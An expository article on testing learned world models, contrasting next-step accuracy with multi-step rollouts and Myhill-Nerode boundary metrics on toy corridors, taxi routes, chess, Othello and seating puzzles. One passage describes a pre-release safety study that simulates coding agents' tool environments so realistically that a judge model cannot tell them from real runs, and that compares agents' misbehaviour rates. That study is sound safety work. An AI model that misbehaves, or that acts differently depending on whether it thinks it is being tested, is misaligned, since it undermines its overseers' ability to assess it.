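# Testing Learned World Models by Multi-Step Rollouts Instead of Next-Step Accuracy

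## World models, states and rollouts

A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. For example, it can predict the next camera image from the current one and a planned movement of a robot's arm, or the page that loads after a click on a web page. Most of the work comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial, error and reward. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with Deep Visual Foresight, which predicted future pixels from a robot's candidate actions and used the predictions to choose among them. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned environment. The Dreamer agents learned policies (rules for choosing actions) from experience simulated by their world models, and MuZero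 searched ahead using a learned dynamics model that doesn't reconstruct observations.

The term "world model" has since spread to video generators and many other systems. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what would happen if the agent took given actions from its current situation, while the broad sense covers anything that predicts or generates future states, whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions. They argue that much of the confusion in the field comes from using evidence for the broad claim to support the narrow one. For example, a developer who sees a convincing video of a robot picking up a cup learns little about what would have happened with a different grip.

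### Explicit and implicit world models

An explicit world model has prediction of the environment as its job. Its training data are triples of a state, an action and the state that followed, and it learns a function

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t),$$

where the hat marks a prediction. The states can be images, lists of numbers or plain text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey the textual kind, in which the predicted state may be a terminal's output or a user's reply.

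An implicit world model is the set of states and rules implied by a sequence model's predictions, though the model was trained only to predict what comes next. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The training data contained no map, but each turn to which the model gives more than negligible probability implies a street, and together these streets form a map, which may be inaccurate. Transcripts of board games can be used in the same way, because the rules determine which moves are legal.

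Tests of behaviour, however long, examine only what a model predicts, so they leave open how it does so and whether the network contains anything like a map. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) reserve the term "world model" for networks whose internal activations yield a simplified state of the world through some simple function. They note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. A complete table would also pass any rollout test, because it holds an entry for every sequence of moves.

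### A corridor of five rooms

A toy environment can illustrate these terms. It has five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in room 1 and has two moves, left (L) and right (R). L is illegal in room 1, and R is illegal in room 5.

The state is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next. In the corridor, the state is only the room number, not how long the agent has walked or how often it has turned round. In the taxi data, the state is the current intersection and the destination, since a ride has to end at its destination. A transition is the move from one state to the next under an action. For example, R takes the agent from room 3 to room 4. A history is the record of what has happened so far, such as RR, and a continuation is a sequence of steps that may follow it.

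The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA: a finite set of states with a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The standard notation, which Vafa and colleagues follow, is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. For the corridor its parts are these:

- $Q$, the states: the five rooms, plus a reject state that catches every illegal move and has no way out.
- $\Sigma$, the symbols: L and R.
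- $\delta$, the transition function: $\delta(3, R) = 4$, for instance, and $\delta(5, R) = \text{reject}$.
- $q_0$, the start state: room 1.
- $F$, the accepting states: all five rooms.

A sequence of moves is valid if it never reaches the reject state. From room 3, the continuations RR and LL are valid, but RRR and LLL are not.

Different histories can lead to the same state. From room 1, RR goes through room 2 to room 3, while RRLR goes to 2, 3, back to 2 and again to 3. What the agent may do next depends only on the room it is in, so the same continuations are valid after both histories. Formally, two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $x$, $h_1x$ is valid exactly when $h_2x$ is. In a DFA without redundant states, each state corresponds to one class of equivalent histories, so we can test whether a model tracks states without looking inside it.

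A sequence model trained on walks through the corridor would be given strings such as RRLR, without room numbers. After any string, it assigns one probability to L and another to R. Trained networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so researchers set a small threshold and count a move as allowed when its probability is above it. If the model still allows R after RRRR, when the walker is at the end wall, its predictions imply a corridor with an opening in that wall.

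Most environments are more complicated than this. When chance is involved, the rule gives a distribution over next states, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, instead of a single next state, so an imagined future can differ from the real one even if the model is correct. The agent also often sees only part of the state. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, where the description of a room may leave out what is inside a closed drawer. The contents still affect what happens when the agent opens it. A model of such a world has to infer the hidden part from the history, or start with a fuller description than the agent gets.

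### Scoring one step, scoring many

Suppose an explicit model of the corridor learns every transition except R in room 3, which it wrongly predicts will leave the agent in room 3. The test sequence is RRRLL.

In next-step scoring, the model receives the true history before each prediction and predicts one step ahead. Next-step accuracy is how often the prediction is right or, for a sequence model, valid. In a rollout, the model receives the true starting state and then predicts each later state from its own previous output, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$. The tester chooses the number of steps, called the horizon.

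| Move | True room afterwards | Next-step prediction | Rollout prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 3 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) |
| L | 3 | 3 | 2 (wrong) |
| L | 2 | 2 | 1 (wrong) |

The same model scores 80% on next-step accuracy and 40% on the rollout. It has a single fault, which next-step scoring counts only once because the tester resets the model to the correct room before each move. In the rollout, later predictions start from the wrong room. After the fifth move, the model places the agent in room 1 and would treat another L as illegal, although it is legal in the real corridor. Errors do not always persist like this; they can also grow or fade.

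The procedure differs slightly for a sequence model, because the model also generates the moves. The tester supplies the beginning of a sequence, and the model repeatedly generates a next move from the history so far, which includes its own earlier moves. The model doesn't predict a room that the tester can compare with the true one, so the tester checks whether the moves are legal and, if the task has a goal, whether they reach it.

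Many explicit models predict in a compressed internal representation, and they use different parts of the network depending on whether real observations are available. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a generic design in which a recurrent state $h_t$ summarises the past and a latent state $z_t$ encodes the present. While real observations $x_t$ keep arriving, an encoder samples $z_t$ from $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. In a rollout there are no observations, so the dynamics model samples $\hat{z}_t$ from $p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ and uses that sample to compute the next recurrent state. Oh uses "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for imagined ones, a useful distinction that other authors do not always make.

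Some groups run both tests on the same model. Li and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on recorded play. Given the true history in the household game, it predicted the next state correctly 99.87% of the time. A prediction counted as correct only if the text and the signal for task success both matched exactly. For the longer test, an agent played whole tasks inside the model, and the researchers then carried out its actions in the real game.

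*EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that stand in for software environments, deliberately scores one step at a time so that a program can check each step independently and failures to simulate a step are not confused with failures to keep track of the state. This separation makes it easier to find which rule a model has wrong, but it leaves out state tracking, which rollouts require.

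"One step" can mean a token, a video frame or a longer block, depending on the system. PiL-World, a robot video model, predicts 15 frames at a time, spaced three time steps apart, so a single prediction covers 45 time steps. Horizons from different systems can be compared only after they are converted to the same unit.

### Who chooses the actions

In an open-loop rollout, the actions are fixed in advance, usually by taking them from a recording. In a closed-loop rollout, an agent chooses the next action after seeing each predicted observation. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, distinguish the two by whether the policy gets a new query on the generated images.

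An agent with the rule "go right until room 5, then turn back" plays RRRR and then L in the real corridor. In the faulty model, it reaches room 3, where R leaves it in place, so it tries R forever. An open-loop test with the recorded moves RRRRL would show that the model predicts the wrong rooms, but not that the agent behaves differently, because the recording supplies the moves regardless. *WALL-SS* (2026) likewise argues that errors in a robot rollout can change later actions, so accuracy on replayed actions cannot settle whether a world model is fit to evaluate policies. Its test therefore ran the same frozen policies in the model and on a physical robot and compared the outcomes of 600 matched pairs.

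Open-loop and closed-loop rollouts are both in current use, for different purposes. *Rollback* (2026) measures open-loop drift by feeding the recorded actions of eight failed attempts at a block-extraction task into the model, five times each, and comparing the generated video with the real recordings. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a closed-loop protocol in which the recordings supply only the first frames. The policy then acts on generated images and generated readings of the robot's own joints, and most tasks take more than 80 rounds of this exchange between policy and model. Open-loop tests allow a frame-by-frame comparison because the real and generated runs share the same actions. When the agent reacts to what the model generates, the two runs may diverge early, so the fair comparison is between their outcomes.

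The meaning of "open-loop" varies. Yu and colleagues call a test open-loop when the model predicts from a true history, so their distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests is closer to the one between next-step scoring and rollouts. A reader who sees "strong open-loop results" needs to check whether the model ever had to continue from its own output.

### Agreement with itself and agreement with the world

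A model is self-consistent when its predictions agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Its fidelity is how well those predictions match what happens in the real environment. Self-consistency is so popular because, unlike fidelity, it can be measured without access to that environment or a trusted record of it.

*World Models as Group Actions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three self-consistency conditions for models of movement. Doing nothing should change nothing, a movement followed by its reverse should lead back to the start, and two ways of splitting up the same overall movement should end in the same place. In a deterministic world, a clear violation proves there is an error somewhere, because two conflicting predictions about the same situation cannot both be right.

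Passing these consistency checks proves much less than failing them, because a wrong model can also pass. Suppose a model joins the five rooms into a ring, so that R from room 5 leads to room 1 and L from room 1 leads to room 5. Every move can be undone and every pair of equivalent routes agrees, but the model is wrong about both ends of the corridor. It even satisfies the three conditions more neatly than the real corridor, where walls make some moves impossible. *IMPLY* (2026) gives a physical example, in which a model that always imagines the same plausible object, whatever lies on the table, is "perfectly self-consistent and wrong". In its experiments with a learned model, selecting evidence by self-consistency gave the right evidence for 52% of objects, which is chance level. Anchoring the score to two observed pushes of the real object was enough to detect a model that ignored the object.

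### Who relies on rollouts

A planner uses rollouts to choose actions. It proposes several action sequences, rolls each one out in the model and carries out the most promising, often only its first action before planning again. Agents in the Dreamer line learn from rollouts, which give them experience that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to collect on a real machine. In both cases the agent acts on predictions it has not checked.

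A third group uses the model as a test environment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, does this for coding agents. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast, and an exact copy of everything the model might touch is often infeasible. So a second language model simulated the replies of the agent's tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right point in time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A judge model trying to tell real from simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids. This is evidence that the simulated runs look real, but a reply can look real and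 still differ from what the live system would have returned. Williams and colleagues therefore also compared rates of misbehaviour, and found them similar in simulated and real internal traffic when the same model produced both.

For robots, the aim is to estimate a policy's success rate without running every trial on hardware. Ma and colleagues compared PiL-World with an earlier model, Ctrl-World, on three tasks with a two-armed robot. The average gap between imagined and real success rates was 63.2 percentage points for Ctrl-World and 12.0 for PiL-World. On the block-stacking task, which had 40 test cases, the models were close when predicting a single step with the true actions. Ctrl-World scored 0.1277 and PiL-World 0.1208 on a measure of visual difference where lower is better. In closed-loop rollouts, however, the policy succeeded 4.9% of the time in Ctrl-World and 33.3% in PiL-World,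 compared with 50% on the real robot.

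## Why high next-step accuracy can hide a wrong state

For a sequence model, next-step scoring is usually the next-token test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a real sequence, takes the token with the highest predicted probability and checks whether it is legal. The score is the percentage of legal predictions over all positions in all test sequences. The prediction doesn't have to match the real next token, so in chess any legal move counts.

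### From board games to taxi routes

The test came into use with board games. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on 200,000 chess games written as pairs of squares, so that f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. A tester can ask about a single piece by adding its square, such as f1, after the game so far. The model's next token then predicts where that piece will go. If the piece is a bishop and the predicted square is one it couldn't reach from f1, this suggests that the model has the board wrong. In 1,000 test positions, 51 to 100 moves into games, the top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that could legally move.

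Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello for the test. Each disc a player places must flip at least one of the opponent's, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which the transcript never lists. A transformer trained on 20 million random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the random training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

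The transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi directions all had next-step scores that rounded to 100%, although none was perfect. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) still uses the next-step test, applies it to newer language models, and adds a version in which the model has to produce two moves at a time.

### When one step is enough

There is a good theoretical reason to test single steps. Vafa and colleagues say that a model satisfies exact next-token prediction if, for every valid history $h$ and every symbol $a$,

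$$m(a \mid h) > 0 \iff \delta(q(h), a) \neq \text{reject},$$

where $m(a \mid h)$ is the probability the model gives to $a$, and $q(h)$ is the true state after $h$. In other words, the model allows every legal symbol and no illegal one. A model recovers the automaton if, after every valid history, the continuations it can generate, of any length, are exactly the valid ones. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

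One direction is immediate because a single symbol is a continuation of length one. For the other, take a continuation $a_1 a_2 \dots a_k$ after a valid history. The reject state has no way out, so the continuation is valid exactly when each symbol is legal at its position. The model can generate the continuation exactly when it gives each symbol a positive probability at that position. As long as the symbols so far are legal, the history is still valid, so the exactness condition also covers the next symbol. If every symbol is legal, the model can therefore generate the continuation. Otherwise, the model gives the first illegal symbol zero probability and cannot generate the continuation.

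The next-token test checks much less than this theorem requires, since it covers only the top prediction on a sample of histories. Even a perfect score over all valid histories would establish only that the model is what Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call sound, meaning that the step it chooses is valid after every valid history that can be continued. Suppose the corridor had a third move, "wait", that was legal in every room. A model that always ranked "wait" first would be sound without any information about where the walker was.

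### Scoring above 99% without knowing the board

A model can predict next steps almost exactly without having recovered any of the state, although exact prediction would be enough to show that it had. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is a drop into a full column, so the state is the number of disks in each column.

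Let each column hold 1,000 disks, and let the model give every column a probability of 1/7 after every history. Its output never changes, so it contains no information about the board. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, which makes $1001^7$ states. In $1000^7$ of them no column is full, and any guess is legal. Their share is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

The model is therefore certain to make a legal prediction in 99.3% of states. In the rest, its prediction is still often legal, because one full column leaves six open. Averaged over all states, a random guess lands in a full column with probability 1/1001, so the model's guesses are legal 99.9% of the time.

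A rollout gives a very different result. A complete game has 7,000 moves, and the model finishes one legally only if its guesses happen to fall exactly 1,000 times in each column. The probability is

$$\frac{7000!}{(1000!)^7 \, 7^{7000}} \approx 1.07 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about one game in 94 billion.

A long enough corridor behaves the same way. Suppose it has 1,000 rooms and a model always gives L and R equal probability. The model's guesses are always legal in the 998 rooms between the ends and legal half the time in each end room, so its average score over all rooms is 99.9%. The same model would score 80% in the original five-room corridor. Its score is higher in the long corridor only because both moves are legal in a larger share of the rooms.

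A model that always predicts R does even better, although it implies a corridor with no right-hand wall. It is wrong only in room 1,000, which a walker starting from room 1 needs at least 999 moves to reach. On test walks of up to 999 moves, it scores exactly 100%, because even the last prediction comes after at most 998 moves.

### How the errors stay out of sight

In these examples, most steps reveal almost nothing about the state. After ten moves of cumulative Connect-4, no column holds more than ten disks, so any sequence of 990 further moves is legal from every possible board. A model could fail to distinguish those boards for hundreds of moves without predicting an illegal move.

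Asking for the full set of legal symbols at each step doesn't necessarily reveal a wrong state. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) requires a model to mark, at every point in a string, which symbols can still lead to a valid ending and whether the string is already complete. It also constructs automata for which these labels are nearly useless. Given any automaton $A$ that accepts some strings of $N$ bits, the new automaton reads $N+1$ bits. It accepts every string that ends in 1, and a string that ends in 0 only if $A$ accepts the first $N$ bits. Before each of the first $N$ bits, both 0 and 1 are legal whatever state $A$ is in, so only the label for the final bit depends on the state.

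If $N$ is 99, a model that always marks both bits as legal labels at least 99 of the 100 steps correctly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the remaining label for all such automata. Bhattamishra and colleagues count a string as correct only if every label in it is correct, which exposes the failure that a per-step average would hide.

Averaging causes the same problem for perplexity, a standard measure of language models based on the probability they give to the correct tokens. Its logarithm is the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens, so lower is better. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study the task of copying a string of bits. They prove that if a transformer of a common type can copy some endless string with certainty at every length, then there are other strings that it copies wrongly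 even as its log-perplexity on them approaches zero with increasing length. For example, suppose a model copies 999 zeros with near certainty but gives the final 1 a probability of only 0.001. The log-perplexity is very low, about $\ln(1000)/1000 = 0.007$, but the copy is wrong. They observed this pattern with strings of zeros ending in a 1, both in a small transformer and in Google's Gemma 3 4B. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* also attributes perplexity's unreliability on long texts to averaging, which obscures the few tokens that depend on distant context.

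Average accuracy also depends on which histories are in the test set. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, and those trained on the largest datasets made legal predictions 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on their own test games, but none of the 24 was sound. One of them, trained on 16 million human games, continued games from given openings against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. It made an illegal move in 10.7% of games after openings from its training data, and in 49.5% after 60 random opening moves, 30 by each side. The rules were the same in both cases, so the model's high score on human games was partly due to the kind of games it was tested on.

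Predicting the state directly doesn't remove this dependence. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million games to output the complete position after every move, and counted an answer as correct only if all 75 of its parts were right. On human games, scores largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, and differences between architectures became hard to see. On random legal games cut to the same lengths, those differences were still visible at about 43 million parameters, the largest size tested.

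A legal top prediction also doesn't show whether the model can identify the other legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues checked as many of the model's top-ranked squares as the piece had legal destinations, so if a bishop had five legal moves, they checked whether the top five squares were legal. The score fell from 97.7% for the top square alone to 85.6%. Part of the drop may come from the model's knowledge of what players tend to do, rather than from errors about the position. People had reasons to play the moves in the training games, so a model trained on them can give a legal but pointless move a low probability.

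Finally, the tester can give away the hard part of the answer by supplying the true history. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) demonstrates this on a graph with several arms leading out from a centre. The model has to write out the path from the centre to a given end node, and the only decision is which arm to enter. Once the tester supplies the first node of the correct arm, the model can find each later node by following the only edge that leads onwards. With five arms of four nodes each, a model that picks an arm at random would get the first node right 20% of the time and the other three always, an average of 80%. If it had to write the whole path itself, it would succeed only 20% of the time. More training data doesn't prevent the shortcut, since it works on every example.

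Next-step tests also keep the model's own mistakes out of its input, because they supply the true history at every step. They therefore cannot detect whether earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models are more likely to make mistakes when their earlier errors are in the context. Larger models were no less prone to this, although letting models reason before answering reduced it.

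### What the test is good for

The next-token test is easy to run. It needs only recorded sequences and a program that lists the legal moves, and a transformer can produce its predictions for every position of a game in one pass. A single illegal top prediction after a valid history disproves soundness. In Othello, the rate of illegal moves was 93.29% before training and 0.01% after, which is strong evidence that the network learned a great deal about which moves are legal.

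Next-step accuracy is much less useful for comparing good models. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares four ways of training a transformer on the Manhattan routes, and all four scored 100% on the next-token test. For new pairs of start and destination, 97.0% to 98.7% of the complete routes they generated were valid. When two histories led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the models gave matching continuations 32% to 71% of the time.

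A tester also cannot check enough histories for the equivalence theorem to apply. Even the corridor has infinitely many valid histories, and Othello has far too many to check. Balogh and Jelasity add that, by a classic result in learning theory, no method is guaranteed to recover a language exactly from valid samples alone, even when a finite automaton generates it, although soundness is learnable in principle.

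There is a stronger defence of next-token prediction as a way to train models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from an earlier result about training on $n$ complete sequences with the usual logarithmic loss. If the true distribution $P$ is among the $|\Pi|$ distributions that the model can represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned distribution $\hat{P}$ satisfies

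$$D_H^2(\hat{P}, P) \leq \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions over whole sequences are identical. Sequence length does not appear in the bound, so errors need not build up over a long rollout. The guarantee fails if the model cannot represent the true distribution. Training can then select a model whose squared distance from that distribution grows in proportion to sequence length, up to a limit, even though a much better model was available. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth in general. The guarantee also concerns the whole distribution over sequences, so a high percentage of legal top predictions is not evidence that its conditions hold.

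A tester needs a measure of closeness that refers to states to say that a model has nearly recovered an automaton. Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, propose one with two tolerances. When two histories lead to the same state, the model's behaviour after them may differ by at most $\epsilon$. When they lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that distinguish those states must differ by at least $\delta$. The uniform model of cumulative Connect-4 always behaves the same way, so it meets the first requirement even with $\epsilon = 0$ but fails the second for every positive $\delta$.

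## Comparing what the model allows after different histories

Laufer and Kleinberg's two requirements go back to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. The theorem connects the states of an automaton with the continuations that are valid after each history.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

Equivalence divides the histories into groups. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the valid sequences if and only if there are finitely many groups. The smallest such automaton has exactly one state for each group.

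Histories that reach the same state are equivalent, so an automaton needs at least one state for each group of equivalent histories. One state per group is also enough, because the groups themselves can serve as the states. If two histories are in the same group, adding the same symbol to both produces histories that also share a group, so the current group and the next symbol determine the next group.

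Move sequences in the corridor fall into six groups, one for each room and one for all sequences that contain an illegal move, since no continuation can make those valid again. For any two groups, at least one continuation is valid after one but not the other, so a tester who looks far enough ahead can in principle detect any confusion between two states from the model's behaviour alone.

### Interior and boundary

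Rooms 2 and 3 show why checking one step is not enough. Both allow L and R, so comparing only the next move does not distinguish them. But RRR is legal from room 2 and not from room 3, where the third move hits the end wall, while LL is legal only from room 3 of the two.

Vafa and colleagues define the interior of a pair of states as the set of continuations that are valid from both, such as RR or LR for rooms 2 and 3. The boundary of the first state against the second contains the continuations that are valid from the first and become invalid from the second only at their last symbol. RRR is on the boundary of room 2 against room 3, but RRRL is not, because it becomes invalid from room 3 at its third move. With a limit of five moves, this boundary has four members: RRR, LRRRR, RLRRR and RRLRR. The boundary of room 3 against room 2 is a different set, and its shortest member is LL.

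Formally, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are valid from state $q$ in the true world $W$. The boundary is

$$B^W(q_1, q_2) = \{a_1 \dots a_k \in L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2) : a_1 \dots a_j \in L^W(q_1) \cap L^W(q_2) \text{ for } 1 \le j < k\}.$$

The interior can be enormous. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest continuation on the boundary has four moves, yet about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both boards.

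A model accepts a continuation after history $h$ if it gives every symbol in the continuation a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$. Let $L^m(h)$ be the set of continuations the model accepts after $h$. The model's boundary $B^m(h_1, h_2)$ is defined in the same way as the true boundary, with $L^m(h_1)$ and $L^m(h_2)$ in place of the true sets.

### From boundaries to scores

Suppose that $h_1$ leads to $q_1$ and $h_2$ leads to $q_2$. Boundary recall is the share of true differences between the states that the model reproduces:

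$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W(q_1, q_2) \cap (L^m(h_1) \setminus L^m(h_2))|}{|B^W(q_1, q_2)|}.$$

Boundary precision is the share of the model's differences that are true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(h_1, h_2) \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(h_1, h_2)|}.$$

In the faulty corridor model described earlier, a walker in room 3 stays there after R. A sequence model could track the room by this rule and accept any move that is legal in the room it has reached. One test compares RR, which leads to room 3, with R, which leads to room 2, using continuations of up to four moves. The true boundary is LL, LRLL and RLLL. The model correctly accepts the first two after RR and rejects them after R, but it rejects RLLL after both, so its recall is 2/3. Its precision is 1 because LL and LRLL are the only differences it implies, and both are real. When the two histories are swapped, recall falls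 to 0 because the model never rejects an R and so cannot reproduce any difference that depends on the right-hand wall.

The distinction metric averages precision and recall over pairs of different states. The compression metric uses two histories that lead to the same state. Such histories have no true boundary between them, so recall is undefined and every difference the model implies is an error. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

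In the corridor, RR and RRRL both lead to room 3. The faulty model places the walker in room 3 after RR but in room 2 after RRRL. It allows both L and R after either history, so comparing single moves doesn't reveal the error. It fails the compression test because it accepts LL after RR but not after RRRL.

Neither metric is enough without the other. The uniform Connect-4 model, for example, would score perfectly on compression and 0 on distinction recall.

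### The procedure on taxi routes

Computing a transformer's full boundary would mean checking exponentially many continuations, so Vafa and colleagues estimate it by sampling. With 4,580 intersections, the taxi data have about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. The compression test has five steps:

1. Draw a state at random.
2. Choose a length and take two random walks of that length backwards from the intersection. Read forwards, they are two different histories that reach the same place, and both get the same destination.
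3. Set the acceptance threshold, normally $\epsilon = 0.01$.
4. Let the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first history, using only symbols above the threshold.
5. Check every symbol of those continuations after the second history. If any falls below the threshold, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.

Sampling can miss disagreements but can't produce false ones, so the result is an upper bound on the true score. The order of the histories also matters, because the continuations are sampled only from the first history. In the corridor example, continuations sampled after RRRL would all pass after RR, so the tester would find the fault only by starting from RR.

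To measure distinction, the tester draws two different states and a history for each. The street map gives the true boundary for continuations of up to five moves, which is enough to calculate recall. To calculate precision, the tester again samples 30 continuations after the first history, keeps those that the model rejects after the second, and cuts each one at the symbol where the difference appears. The tester then uses the map to check whether each difference is real.

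### What the taxi models scored

The models learned from three sets of routes, all cut off at 100 directions. The first set contained the shortest path for each of 2.9 million taxi rides. The second contained 31 million noisy shortest paths, for which the researchers added random, traffic-like delays to the streets and recalculated the best route 50 times. The third contained 91 million random walks, which take a random street at each intersection. The results below are for the best model on each set, which had 89.3 million parameters for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of the other two sets. The state probe is a small classifier trained to read the current intersection from the model's internal activations.

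| Training routes | Next-step accuracy | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-path model had high next-step accuracy but represented the state poorly. It usually treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. When two routes did lead to different places, it reproduced only a fifth of the short sequences of turns that are possible from one place but not the other. It still found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

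The random-walk model is harder to judge because it almost always separated different states but failed on half of the pairs of histories that lead to the same state. These failures appear only over several steps. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared single next moves.

A second laboratory has reproduced the shortest-path result. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a transformer of similar size on the same routes for 30 passes. It scored 0.108 for compression, 0.357 for distinction precision and 0.210 for distinction recall. They also trained variants to predict four or eight tokens ahead. The best variant raised the average cosine similarity between internal activations after two equivalent histories from 0.693 to 0.851, but its compression score reached only 0.143.

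### Why random routes help

Random walks include streets that a sensible driver would avoid. In shortest-path data, a legal turn away from the destination is almost as rare as a turn where there is no street, so the model can give both a negligible probability with little increase in training loss. Balogh and Jelasity describe the same problem in models trained on good chess games. Random walks also reach each intersection by many more routes, including loops and reversals. Predicting well after all of these routes depends more on tracking the current position and less on the pattern of the route.

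The quantity of data is a less convincing explanation. The random-walk set has about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set, and its model is much larger. But the model for noisy shortest paths has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and was trained on a total of 8.4 billion tokens over five passes. The random-walk model was trained on only 4.7 billion, in one pass, and still scored ten times higher on compression.

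Part of the random-walk model's advantage may come from the test, which uses random walks as histories. These resemble that model's training data but differ from the data of a model trained only on efficient routes. The test is fair for judging whether a model has recovered the whole automaton, since the definition covers every valid history, but less so for predicting how the model will do on ordinary rides.

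The gap persists even on familiar routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged each model's activations at every intersection and used the averages to identify the current position on new rides of the kind the model had trained on. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, compared with 17.1% of intersections in the noisy-shortest-paths model and 12.7% in the shortest-paths model.

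### Othello and seating puzzles

The contrast is even sharper in Othello. Vafa and colleagues took the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, simulated 1,000 random games, and looked for boards that at least two games had reached. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. The one trained on random games scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. It also had the higher next-step accuracy, but by a much smaller margin.

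The random-game result also shows that a transformer can score close to perfect, even though a single disagreement fails a pair. Low scores elsewhere are therefore not just due to the test being too strict.

To test large language models, the researchers used a puzzle with three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. Different statements can lead to the same state. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave one arrangement, and "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3" leave the same one. A further statement is valid if it is true in at least one remaining arrangement.

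The researchers did not have token probabilities for these models, so they asked each one whether a further statement was possible and let it reason before answering. In the compression test, the model judged up to five further statements after each of two equivalent sets, and failed if its answer for any statement differed between the sets. In the distinction test, the two sets were not equivalent, and the model had to accept a statement after one and reject it after the other.

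| Model | Puzzle accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

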